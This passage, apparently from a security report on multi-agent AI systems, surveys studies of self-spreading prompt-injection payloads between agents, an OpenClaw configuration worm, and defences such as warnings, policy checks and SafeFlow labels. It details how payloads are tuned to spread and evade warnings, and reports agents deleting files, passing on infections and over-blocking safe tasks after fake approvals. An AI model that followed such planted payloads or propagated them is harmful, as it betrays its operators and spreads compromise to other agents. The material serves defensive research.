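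The payloads worked partly by making the action seem helpful. *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep, describes a trial in which Haiku deleted a folder containing login credentials and a coding project after the payload convinced it that the files were a mess left by an earlier user of a shared machine. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents are also more willing to recommend an action to others when they believe it is useful.

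The results for actions differed from those for ideologies. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible as Haiku to the action payloads, even though these had been tuned on Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers put the payload directly in its SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. The researchers also tried to tune payloads with harmless actions against Sonnet, but failed because it still objected to the self-copying.

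So a model's refusal of an extreme ideology is a poor guide to how it will treat a request that looks like routine maintenance. This matters for the invoice team because an attacker there would probably care more about what the coding agent runs than about what it believes.

### How the message changes on the way

The ideologies spread less easily along the chain than the actions did. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked whether an infected agent still held the original view by asking questions that might bring it out, such as how to smoothly shut down a group of outdated AI agents.

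In some chains, agents kept infecting each other at the same rate while the ideology faded. A payload about American dominance began with the claim that agents depended on American technology. Several hops later, agents were telling each other that they depended on Linux and a common type of processor, with no mention of America. A payload about AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real.

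Two things caused this drift. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite OpenClaw's default instructions, so they mixed the payload with those instructions. They also retold the message in their own words and tended to make it more acceptable. Paraphrasing had made Men and colleagues' restaurant claim harder to spread, but here the part that made agents pass the message on survived.

Drift therefore frustrates the attacker but may not end the infection. An operator who searched for the original ideology might find nothing and conclude that the agents had recovered, even though they were still persuading others to save and forward a text.

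The most successful payloads included an instruction to copy them word for word. This limited drift but also made them easier to recognise, as with the email worm. Copies still changed sometimes. In runs of 20 hops, the researchers deleted everything except SOUL.md between meetings, and all four action payloads survived to the end. They then compared versions from the last hop with the originals in 50 new meetings each. For two of the payloads, some changed versions infected more agents than the originals. These improvements came from small edits that agents made without anyone designing them, and only versions that infected the next agent stayed in the chain.

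### Why an editable instruction file matters

Agents that saved the payload in SOUL.md were much more infectious than agents that saved it elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of meetings between infected and clean agents that ended in each outcome. The rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Where the infected agent kept the payload | New infection | Infected agent did not pass it on | Clean agent did not accept it |
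|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Other files | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Most of the difference comes from whether the infected agent tried to pass the payload on. It made a real attempt in about 77 per cent of meetings if the payload was in its SOUL.md, compared with about 31 per cent if the payload was in another file. The clean agent accepted 71 per cent of these attempts when the payload was in SOUL.md and 55 per cent when it was in another file. An agent reads SOUL.md as part of its own instructions every time it wakes up. If the payload is in another file, the agent may never open that file, or may open it and see no reason to act on it.

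Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule for applying these rates to a large network. If p is the chance of infection per meeting, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p clean agents. This is equivalent to the condition R0 > 1 in the *Agent Smith* equations, since R0 here is the number of meetings multiplied by p.

- For agents with the payload in SOUL.md, 1/0.55 is about 1.8, so two meetings are enough for growth.
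- For agents with the payload in other files, 1/0.17 is about 5.9, so they need six.

Just above these thresholds, growth is slow and uncertain. With two meetings each, agents infected through SOUL.md would each produce 1.1 new infections on average, and about two in three outbreaks starting from a single agent would still die out by chance. With six meetings, the same agents would each produce 3.3, and the number of new infections would grow tenfold in about two generations. Agents infected through other files would each produce only 1.02 with six meetings, so infections would barely grow.

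An operator could therefore slow the spread a great deal by stopping agents from editing the file that goes into their system prompt. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign where each agent stored the payload. Agents that chose another file may have been more doubtful about the payload from the start, or may have received a weaker version. The payloads had also been selected in a system with an editable SOUL.md, and a search in a system without one would probably have found payloads better suited to ordinary files.

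### The odd language of the payloads

Many of the payloads, especially the ideological ones, share a strange style, with language about consciousness, memory, resonance and networks of "nodes", whatever idea they promote. IBTimes UK suggests that such themes may be inherently easier to transmit between AI systems.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues also had Kimi write new payloads, which they did not select for spread, and most of the themes were about as common in these as in the successful ones. Consciousness and persistence, for instance, appeared in 96 per cent of the unselected payloads and 99 per cent of the successful ones. The style seems to come largely from the model that wrote the payloads. Several other models wrote similarly, though Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

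The mystical themes may still help payloads spread somewhat. Removing them usually made harmful ideologies spread less well, but the effect on actions was mixed. The researchers also shifted the internal activations of two small models in a direction associated with the mystical style, and both became more likely to message other agents. However, this could be because the payloads used to find that direction also contained stronger appeals to spread the message. A filter for mystical language would catch many of these payloads, but the file-deleting payload contained little of it.

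### What a warning, a task or some distrust can do

Adding one paragraph to SOUL.md stopped the action payloads almost completely. The paragraph told agents that some of their peers carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent was a sign of one. The researchers used their first draft of it. In many cases, a warned agent also persuaded the infected agent it met to rewrite its own SOUL.md, which removed the infection.

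Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to tune payloads to get past the warning on Haiku. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations, and none got past the first hop. The best one hid its request to spread behind more ordinary advice, but it reached the first agent only about 5 per cent of the time. They argue that the warning works because agents fail to pass on a payload unless it contains a clear request to spread, which is exactly what the warning describes.

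This is persuasive for payloads that spread by explicit request. It does not cover a bias like the one in *Thought Virus*, where no agent asks another to pass anything on. The researchers also acknowledge that a payload with a strong jailbreak might make a model ignore the warning.

The larger gap is that the experiments did not measure how often warned agents refuse legitimate requests. Suppose the planner tells the coding agent to use a new date format and to tell any agent that takes over the work. This normal instruction fits the warning's description of a mind virus. One warned agent admitted that the message it had rejected might have been a genuine system test. The earlier laboratory experiments with memory vaccines showed how much a warning can reduce cooperation, so an operator should test this one on ordinary handovers before relying on it.

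Other conditions reduced the spread without mentioning mind viruses:

- Agents with coding tasks spread payloads less, mostly because infected agents got absorbed in their project files and forgot to pass the payload on.
- Agents that thought they were on a social network for agents trusted messages less and accepted fewer payloads.
- Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect, so OpenClaw's default text already gives some protection.

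Keeping an agent busy with tasks may only delay the spread, because the agent still carries the payload and may pass it on when it has less to do. Giving an agent a detailed personality also didn't protect it the way a warning did. An agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script and promised, in character, to pass it on.

### A worm on OpenClaw itself

The warning did so well against Haiku that it is worth comparing with an attack on the real OpenClaw software. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a worm that gets agents to write a payload into their own configuration file. They ran 2,250 trials with five models, using an unmodified version of OpenClaw on an isolated network.

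The infected agent could pass the payload to a new agent by three routes: sending a link to a web page with instructions, recommending an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the payload as a message and asking the new agent to copy it. The infected agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each. A trial succeeded only if the new agent saved the payload, ran it after a restart, and sent it on during ordinary work. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

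| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

Add-ons were the most effective route overall. GLM-5 rejected most web pages and direct messages but accepted nine out of ten add-ons, perhaps because setting up an add-on normally involves changing files. By the 1/p rule, growth would require fewer than two meetings per infected agent at the overall rate of 63 per cent, and only three even at Kimi's 40 per cent.

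Repeated attempts also made persuasion more likely to succeed. DeepSeek's rate rose from 54 per cent after the first attempt to 78 per cent after up to three, so a single-attempt test would have made the model look considerably safer.

In chains of up to five hops, the payload survived 96 per cent of hops through add-ons, 86 per cent through web pages and 74 per cent through direct messages. An add-on or a web page stays the same however many agents read it, but in direct messages the models gradually reworded the payload, and its commands became vaguer. Once the payload was in the configuration file, no agent removed it unprompted, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials.

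Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written warnings based on advice from OpenClaw users. Without a warning, 65 per cent of attacks succeeded on the four models in this test. The strictest warning was an instruction to agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or add-on. With it, 37 per cent of attacks still succeeded, though that figure comes from only 60 trials.

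Zhang and colleagues explain that agents gave the warning and the payload equal authority because both were in the same file, and followed the payload because it was more concrete. This can explain why an infected agent carried out the payload, but not why a warned agent saved it.

There are several possible reasons why a warning did so much better in *Mind Viruses*. It described the spreading itself, whereas the OpenClaw warnings were about untrusted content and protected files. The worm could also arrive through an add-on and try again after a refusal. Finally, the studies tested different models, and Haiku may obey warnings better than MiniMax or DeepSeek. Until someone tests the same warning on both sets of models, an operator should not assume that a warning will make other models almost completely immune, as the Haiku agents were.

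Technical limits gave clearer results. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands that the payloads used, none of the payloads ran, but 75 per cent of agents still saved the payload and 70 per cent still passed it on. The infection kept spreading without doing harm, as in the failed *Agent Smith* attacks. Running the agent's tools in a temporary container stopped the worm entirely, because the container discarded every change to the configuration file at the end of the session. It would presumably discard useful changes too, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. They found 82 readable OpenClaw configurations on GitHub, and none had this protection switched on, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical users.

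### Almost no spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. It seems an ideal place for a mind virus, so Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy and tried to spread action payloads through its posts. To spread a payload, a clean agent had to read an infected post, save the payload and, after a context wipe, write a post that could infect the next reader.

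No payload infected an agent at the second hop, even when the content was harmless and the agents had an empty SOUL.md. Some agents accepted the first post, but the posts they wrote afterward mixed the payload with philosophical themes from elsewhere on the site, and the next agent to read them ignored the payload.

The researchers had some success only when they had agents run an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md with the payload, instead of relying on the agents to copy it. About 60 per cent of attempts infected another Gemini 3 Flash agent over one hop, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the method failed on Haiku. The researchers did not test longer chains. This method is close to an ordinary computer worm that uses an agent to advertise it.

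The copy had few agents, and those that returned often recognised the same names. They may have seen no point in repeating a message to the same small group, which would make spreading a message look harder than it is on a large site.

To see whether anything had spread on the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts by some 400 accounts that seemed to be trying to start a mind virus. They then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

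Several ideas were less successful than they looked, as the researchers found when they checked who was posting them. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular section of the site, repeat the invitation and remember to keep doing so. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of its traffic. A few other agents repeated the invitation, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. If the invitation had been spreading from agent to agent, it should have continued without those accounts.

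A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular among people, who may have told their agents to join. Fewer than ten of the posts containing its installation command came from other agents.

The search covered only public posts, so it would have missed an idea that spread through private messages or agents' files. It also started by looking for explicit words about copying and instructions, which a subtle payload might avoid. The search is decent evidence that no obvious mind virus had spread widely on Moltbook by March, but it cannot rule out small or subtle ones.

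### Whether the risk is really limited

Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited risk". They point out that payloads take effort to make, often fail on other models, and usually give an attacker no advantage. In a typical coding team, one compromised agent already has access to the shared machine, so the attacker doesn't need to infect the others. On Moltbook, an attacker can reach every agent by posting a lot of spam. A mind virus can give an attacker an advantage when the target agent is several hops from the outside, as in the invoice team.

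This verdict seems fair for the explicit payloads they tested. Musk was more pessimistic and said the spread of such ideas cannot be avoided, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic发布论文预警，智能体悄悄聊天就能传播病毒*. The results with warned agents and with Sonnet 4.6 suggest that it can be, at least for present attacks.

But this conclusion is based on a modest search for payloads. A stronger model found a file-deleting payload that spread on Haiku after reading the transcripts of failed attempts, although the main search had found none. The researchers also did not start from known jailbreaks, though they expect that doing so would help with harmful content. An attacker with more time and a better model could probably succeed where some of these attempts failed, so the failures are weaker evidence about what is possible than the successes are.

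Most experiments also used only Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because they were fairly easy to infect. The results therefore exaggerate the danger for models like Sonnet. They may understate it for other models, because the researchers tuned the payloads on these two. GPT-5.4 already had a successor by the time the paper appeared. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and its Sonnet model resisted best, which is another reason to want independent tests.

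The agents in the chain had little to do and were automatically connected to a partner, both of which encouraged conversation. They also all ran in the same imitation of OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from other software. They adapted their worm to Hermes, which scans add-ons for dangerous commands and loads their full text only when needed. These differences in design lowered the worm's success rate to 57 per cent in 60 trials with MiniMax, compared with 91 per cent for the add-on route on OpenClaw.

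Researchers have begun to study related kinds of spread, including reward hacking (gaming a test's scoring) in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) and false beliefs in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues think the most important question is whether models' ability to persuade other agents grows faster than their ability to resist persuasion. They also warn that a widespread infection would be hard to remove. Unless the clean agents had some immunity, the remaining infected ones could infect them again, so an operator would have to reset most of the infected agents at about the same time.

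## 2026: limiting what a compromised agent can make others do

Warnings work on only some models, and detectors miss some infected agents. An operator can instead assume that an attacker will eventually fool one of the agents, and limit the damage that agent can do. The usual principle is *least privilege*, which means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. In the invoice team, the reading agent needs permission to open web pages but not to run commands.

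Least privilege is harder to apply between agents, because an agent with few permissions can ask one with more to act for it. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, a term from 1988 for a program that misuses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a coding assistant has a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and accidentally passes it on when handing a task to an agent with fewer permissions. An attacker then gets the second agent to delete a private repository or make it public.

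### A check outside the model

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate permission check could stop a confused deputy. In the test pipeline, a Supervisor hands out each task, a Researcher looks up documents, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, an open one called Gemma 4. The test used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe.

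Before the Executor acts, it makes two checks:

- It looks for a signed token, a code that the Validator's side computes from the approval and a secret key. Each token is valid for one task and works only once.
- It asks a *policy oracle*, a program that looks up whether the rules allow this action on this data, whatever the Validator decided.

The policy oracle never reads the documents that the Researcher found, so nothing written in them can persuade it.

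In the first attack, which Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything and signed its approvals with the real key. This assumes the worst case, in which an attacker has already taken over the Validator, and doesn't test how that could happen. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without the two checks and none with them.

Safin and colleagues then switched the checks on one at a time, running all 60 tasks once in each condition. The policy oracle alone stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none. The token failed because the attacker had the key and could produce valid signatures, which show who approved an action but not whether the rules allow it. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, who could not forge an approval or reuse an old one, but Safin and colleagues did not test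 this.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because in most of the tests the policy was a copy of the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results, so its decisions could not be wrong. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same people had written the tasks and the policy, and the policy agreed with the labels in all 60 cases. The experiment shows that a program can enforce a good policy even when the reviewing agent is completely compromised, but not how easily a company could write such a policy for its own agents.

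### Counting failures of the reviewer separately

The protected team took no unsafe actions, so an operator who counted only those might have concluded that the Validator was working. Safin and colleagues therefore also report a *Judgment Bypass Rate*, the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or defeated the Validator's review. For memory poisoning, it was 100 per cent by design, since the routine never reviewed anything.

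The measure is more informative for the second attack, agent hijacking. The Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated claim, with a confidence score, that the task already had approval. The Validator read the Researcher's summary without knowing where it came from.

This attack never led to an unsafe action, even without the token and the policy oracle. The Validator rejected all 72 unsafe tasks across three runs. But the fake approval made it overly cautious, and it also blocked 53 of 108 safe tasks (49 per cent). An attacker could therefore still use this method to disrupt the team.

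To reduce these false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, instructed to remove any claim that somebody has already approved the task and to leave the rest of the summary unchanged. The Validator then wrongly blocked only 8 of the 108 safe tasks (7 per cent).

The Validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks, a Judgment Bypass Rate of 4 per cent, and the policy oracle stopped all three. Safin and colleagues think the obvious fake had made the Validator reject tasks indiscriminately, and that without it the Validator judged each task on its merits and sometimes erred. An operator who installed the Observer without the policy oracle would have got much more work done but probably let three unsafe actions through.

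The false-alarm rate without the Observer varied a lot between runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 28 to 70 per cent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The fake approvals were also blatant. In a separate test, the Observer detected all 60 and removed nothing from 60 clean summaries. It would also remove nothing from an attack that avoided any mention of approval.

### Labels that survive rewording

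A policy that checks each action separately can miss an attack divided between several agents. For example, one agent reads a file of login details, another rewrites it, and a third sends it in an email. The policy may permit each step, even though together they steal the login details.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, address this with *information-flow control*, an older security technique that tracks where sensitive data goes. A program that tracked the exact text would lose it as soon as an agent paraphrased it. SafeFlow attaches its labels to the tasks and messages instead of to the words, and works in five steps:

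1. A language model, helped by a list of telltale phrases and information about the tools, reads the user's request and labels any risks in it.
2. A program draws a graph of the planned tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies each label along every connection, including those where an agent rewrites or summarises something.
3. For each task, a language model gathers the relevant evidence from earlier messages and tool records.
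4. SafeFlow lets low-risk actions proceed but holds back those that nobody can undo. Once it has the record of the whole job, fixed rules decide whether to release them.
5. It reports which path through the graph led to a block.

The standard version has seven labels. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and login details). Four mark risky actions (sending data outside, running code, running something with special privileges, and destroying or overwriting data). The last marks attempts to override the agents' instructions.

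The rules block any action that would send protected data out of the system. They block privileged commands and destructive changes unless the task needs them and the user has authorised the target. They also keep untrusted content from reaching the parts of the system that plan the work or decide which tools agents may use. The language model can point to evidence, but only a fixed rule can remove a label. If a fooled agent describes stolen login details as a "configuration summary", the message still carries the label of the file the details came from.

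### How many attacks SafeFlow stopped

Dai and colleagues took 110 harmful tasks from each of four standard test sets, which cover prompt injection, misuse of tools, risky code and harmful web browsing. They compared SafeFlow with GuardAgent, which uses a separate model as a guard, and with AutoDefense and AegisLLM, which use several cooperating agents. These three defences examine the current prompt and the next action. The table gives averages over the four sets, in per cent.

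| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 95.0 | 1.4 |
| AutoDefense | 45.7 | 80.5 | 16.7 |
| AegisLLM | 30.0 | 85.9 | 10.5 |
| GuardAgent | 27.5 | 86.5 | 9.9 |
| SafeFlow | 12.7 | 90.6 | 5.9 |

SafeFlow missed 56 of the 440 attacks and GuardAgent missed 121, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The figures for AegisLLM are less reliable. Dai and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 36 per cent on one test set, but rates of 44 and 49 per cent for the two kinds of attack in that set, which cannot average to 36.

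SafeFlow's protection seems to come from copying the labels from agent to agent. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose from 12.7 to 22.8 per cent. SafeFlow also blocked 68 of 86 harmful jobs in which every step looked acceptable by itself, after putting the steps together.

SafeFlow did worse against attackers who tried to evade it. When they hid the evidence, split it between more agents, or disguised the tool or its target, their attacks succeeded 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 86 per cent without a defence. Rewriting the requests with a known jailbreak method raised the rate to up to 32 per cent.

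The language model inside SafeFlow also reads untrusted text, so a payload might compromise it. Dai and colleagues tested this by putting false claims of authorisation in retrieved pages. The attack success rate rose only from 12.7 to 15.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. A fooled model can still miss evidence, but it cannot release an action.

### One web page in the invoice team

Suppose the documentation for the new invoice format contains a hidden instruction to upload the company's customer records to an outside address. Without containment, the reading agent includes the instruction in its summary. The planner turns it into a reasonable-sounding step, such as backing up the customer data before the conversion. After these two hops, the coding agent writes and runs a backup program that sends the records to the outside address.

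With a policy check like that of Safin and colleagues, the operator lists in advance what the coding agent may do in this job. It may read the old invoices and write to one output folder. A program outside the model compares each action with this list and refuses the upload. The reading agent and the planner are still fooled, and a signature from the planner would make no difference, because the planner did give the order.

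The policy is harder to write if the team normally emails the finished invoices to an accountant. The coding agent then needs permission to send data out, and a rule that allows any email would also allow the theft. SafeFlow could label the customer records as sensitive when an agent opens them and keep the label even when the planner calls them a backup. It would then block the email, because the conversion doesn't require sending customer records to a stranger.

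This depends on complete records. If the planner leaves the data in the shared folder and the software does not log that the coding agent picked it up, SafeFlow cannot link the two agents' actions. Dai and colleagues list such missing links among the causes of missed attacks.

If the hidden instruction is to put a different bank account number on every converted invoice, the policy check would allow it, because the coding agent is supposed to write invoices to the output folder. No protected data leaves the company either. SafeFlow's rule against untrusted content reaching the planner might help, but this planner has to read summaries of web pages to do its job. Blocking every summary would stop the work, so SafeFlow would have to recognise the hidden sentence as an instruction, which the reading agent and the planner have already failed to do.

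### Harmful text and onward transmission

The biggest limit of permission checks is that they only control actions, and a payload can spread through text. After a check blocks the upload, the hidden instruction is still in the planner's input and perhaps in its memory file. The planner can still write something abusive in its report to the user, or repeat the instruction to an agent with looser permissions in another team.

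A permission check reduces the damage from each infection but does not change the transmission rate β or the recovery rate γ in the epidemic equation. Zhang and colleagues saw this on OpenClaw, where most agents still passed on the worm after the researchers blocked the commands it used.

An operator could partly close this gap by requiring permission for some forms of communication, such as writing to a memory file or contacting another team. SafeFlow's seven labels do not cover ordinary messages between agents, but an operator can add labels and rules before a job starts. A rule could then keep text from web pages out of any file that agents load as instructions. Ordinary messages are harder to control because agents have to exchange them constantly, and checking their content would again depend on recognising a payload.

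### Delay, refused work and policy writing

SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful job. Jobs that it blocked took 9.5 seconds longer and those it let through took 4.3 seconds longer, so the delay for harmless jobs may be closer to 4.3 seconds. The jobs had only 3 to 10 steps, and longer ones would presumably take more time to check. Holding back irreversible actions until the end also causes problems when an agent must send a message and wait for the answer before continuing.

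The loss of useful work is moderate. The team using SafeFlow completed about 4.5 fewer harmless tasks per hundred than the undefended team, and stopped about 57 more attacks per hundred. If one task in a thousand were an attack, the team would lose about 80 harmless tasks for each attack it prevented. That loss would be acceptable if a person could quickly approve the blocked tasks, but people who have to approve many requests stop reading them. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, lists this as a separate threat in *Agentic AI* (2025), because an attacker can deliberately overwhelm the reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, also warns in an issue brief that securing agents involves trade-offs with usability.

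Someone also has to write the policy. Attacks on SafeFlow succeeded 22 per cent of the time with a reduced set of four labels, but 9 per cent of the time with a set of 14 that distinguished risks such as payments and changes to access rights. The larger set raised the false-positive rate only from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent. However, every new label needs examples of evidence, a list of the tools it applies to, and a rule for blocking or releasing the action. A team that only converts invoices can reuse one policy for months, while a general assistant whose requests keep changing would need either very broad permissions or constant policy updates.

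### Official guidance on messages between agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten main security risks of agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe one of them, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", as forged messages that misdirect whole groups of agents. Their announcement names real incidents for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description. Other agents then accept it as legitimate and send it privileged instructions.

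OWASP recommends that operators authenticate and encrypt all messages between agents, and let agents contact only those they need for their role. Agents should be able to lend each other permissions only in workflows the operator has defined beforehand. OWASP also recommends requiring several agents to agree before a high-risk action.

Authentication would stop an attacker from impersonating an agent, but it would not stop a genuine agent that has been compromised. OWASP acknowledges that no cryptographic method can yet certify that a language model is uncompromised. A vote among agents could also fail if they all run the same model, since a payload that compromises one may compromise the rest.

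In the documents it published up to February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still consulting on how to secure agents. In August 2025, it invited comments on a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate use cases for single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and whether existing access-management standards need to change.

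According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would build on existing login and permission standards and study how to trace an agent's actions back to the person who gave it authority. Records that allow this tracing would not stop an attack by themselves, but a system like SafeFlow needs them to connect one agent's actions with another's.

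### Which measures change what

A containment measure can reduce the number of contacts between agents, the chance of transmission at each contact, the time until recovery, or the damage an infected agent does. The first three affect whether an infection spreads, and they reinforce each other. In the *Agent Smith* model, an infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. If every infected memory expired after d rounds, γ would be about 1/d, so d could be at most 2/β. With β = 0.8, memories would have to expire within 2.5 rounds, which would make them almost useless. If another measure cut β to 0.2, agents could keep their memories for 10 rounds.

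OWASP recommends limiting how long agents keep memories, based on how sensitive the memories are. But a payload gets a new date each time an agent copies it, so it may never expire. The software would have to measure a memory's age from when its text first entered the system, which means recording where each memory came from, as OWASP also advises.

Read-only instruction files would keep a payload out of the system prompt, where it was most infectious in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. The payload could still spread through ordinary files and messages, but at a lower rate.

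Having a separate agent read untrusted content protects the agent with powerful tools only if the reading agent cannot pass on hidden instructions. The invoice team already has this separation, but it fails because the reading agent can send the planner any text, as in the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues. A stricter design would let the reading agent fill in only a fixed form, with fields such as date format and column names. An attacker could still enter false values, but would have little room for an instruction.

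OWASP advises operators to isolate a rogue agent together with its memory and message history, and to watch for its return under another identity. Operators also need to quarantine shared files, because later agents can reuse them, as they did in the OpenAI incident.

In the table, "indirectly" means that the evidence comes from a related measure.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
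| Fewer connections between agents | Contacts | Yes. Success of a copying attack fell by more than half in line and star networks |
| Quarantine of flagged agents | Contacts | Yes. Usually limited the spread, but sometimes made attacks more successful |
| Warnings about self-spreading requests | Transmission | Yes. Almost complete protection for Haiku, while more general warnings did much less on OpenClaw |
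| Signed messages | Transmission, from impostors only | Partly. A signed token failed against an attacker with the key |
| Separate agents for untrusted content | Transmission | Indirectly. Separation failed when the first agent could relay commands freely |
| Read-only instruction files | Transmission and recovery | Indirectly. Discarding all changes after each session stopped the OpenClaw worm |
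| Memory expiry | Recovery | Indirectly. Smaller picture albums slowed *Agent Smith* but did not stop it |
| Checking and cleaning each agent's memory | Recovery | Yes. Kept infections below 6 per cent of agents, with some loss of clean memories |
| Policy check before each action | Damage | Yes. Stopped every unsafe action in one small team with a policy written for it |
| Labels that follow information between agents | Damage | Yes. Attack success fell from 69 to 13 per cent on four test sets |
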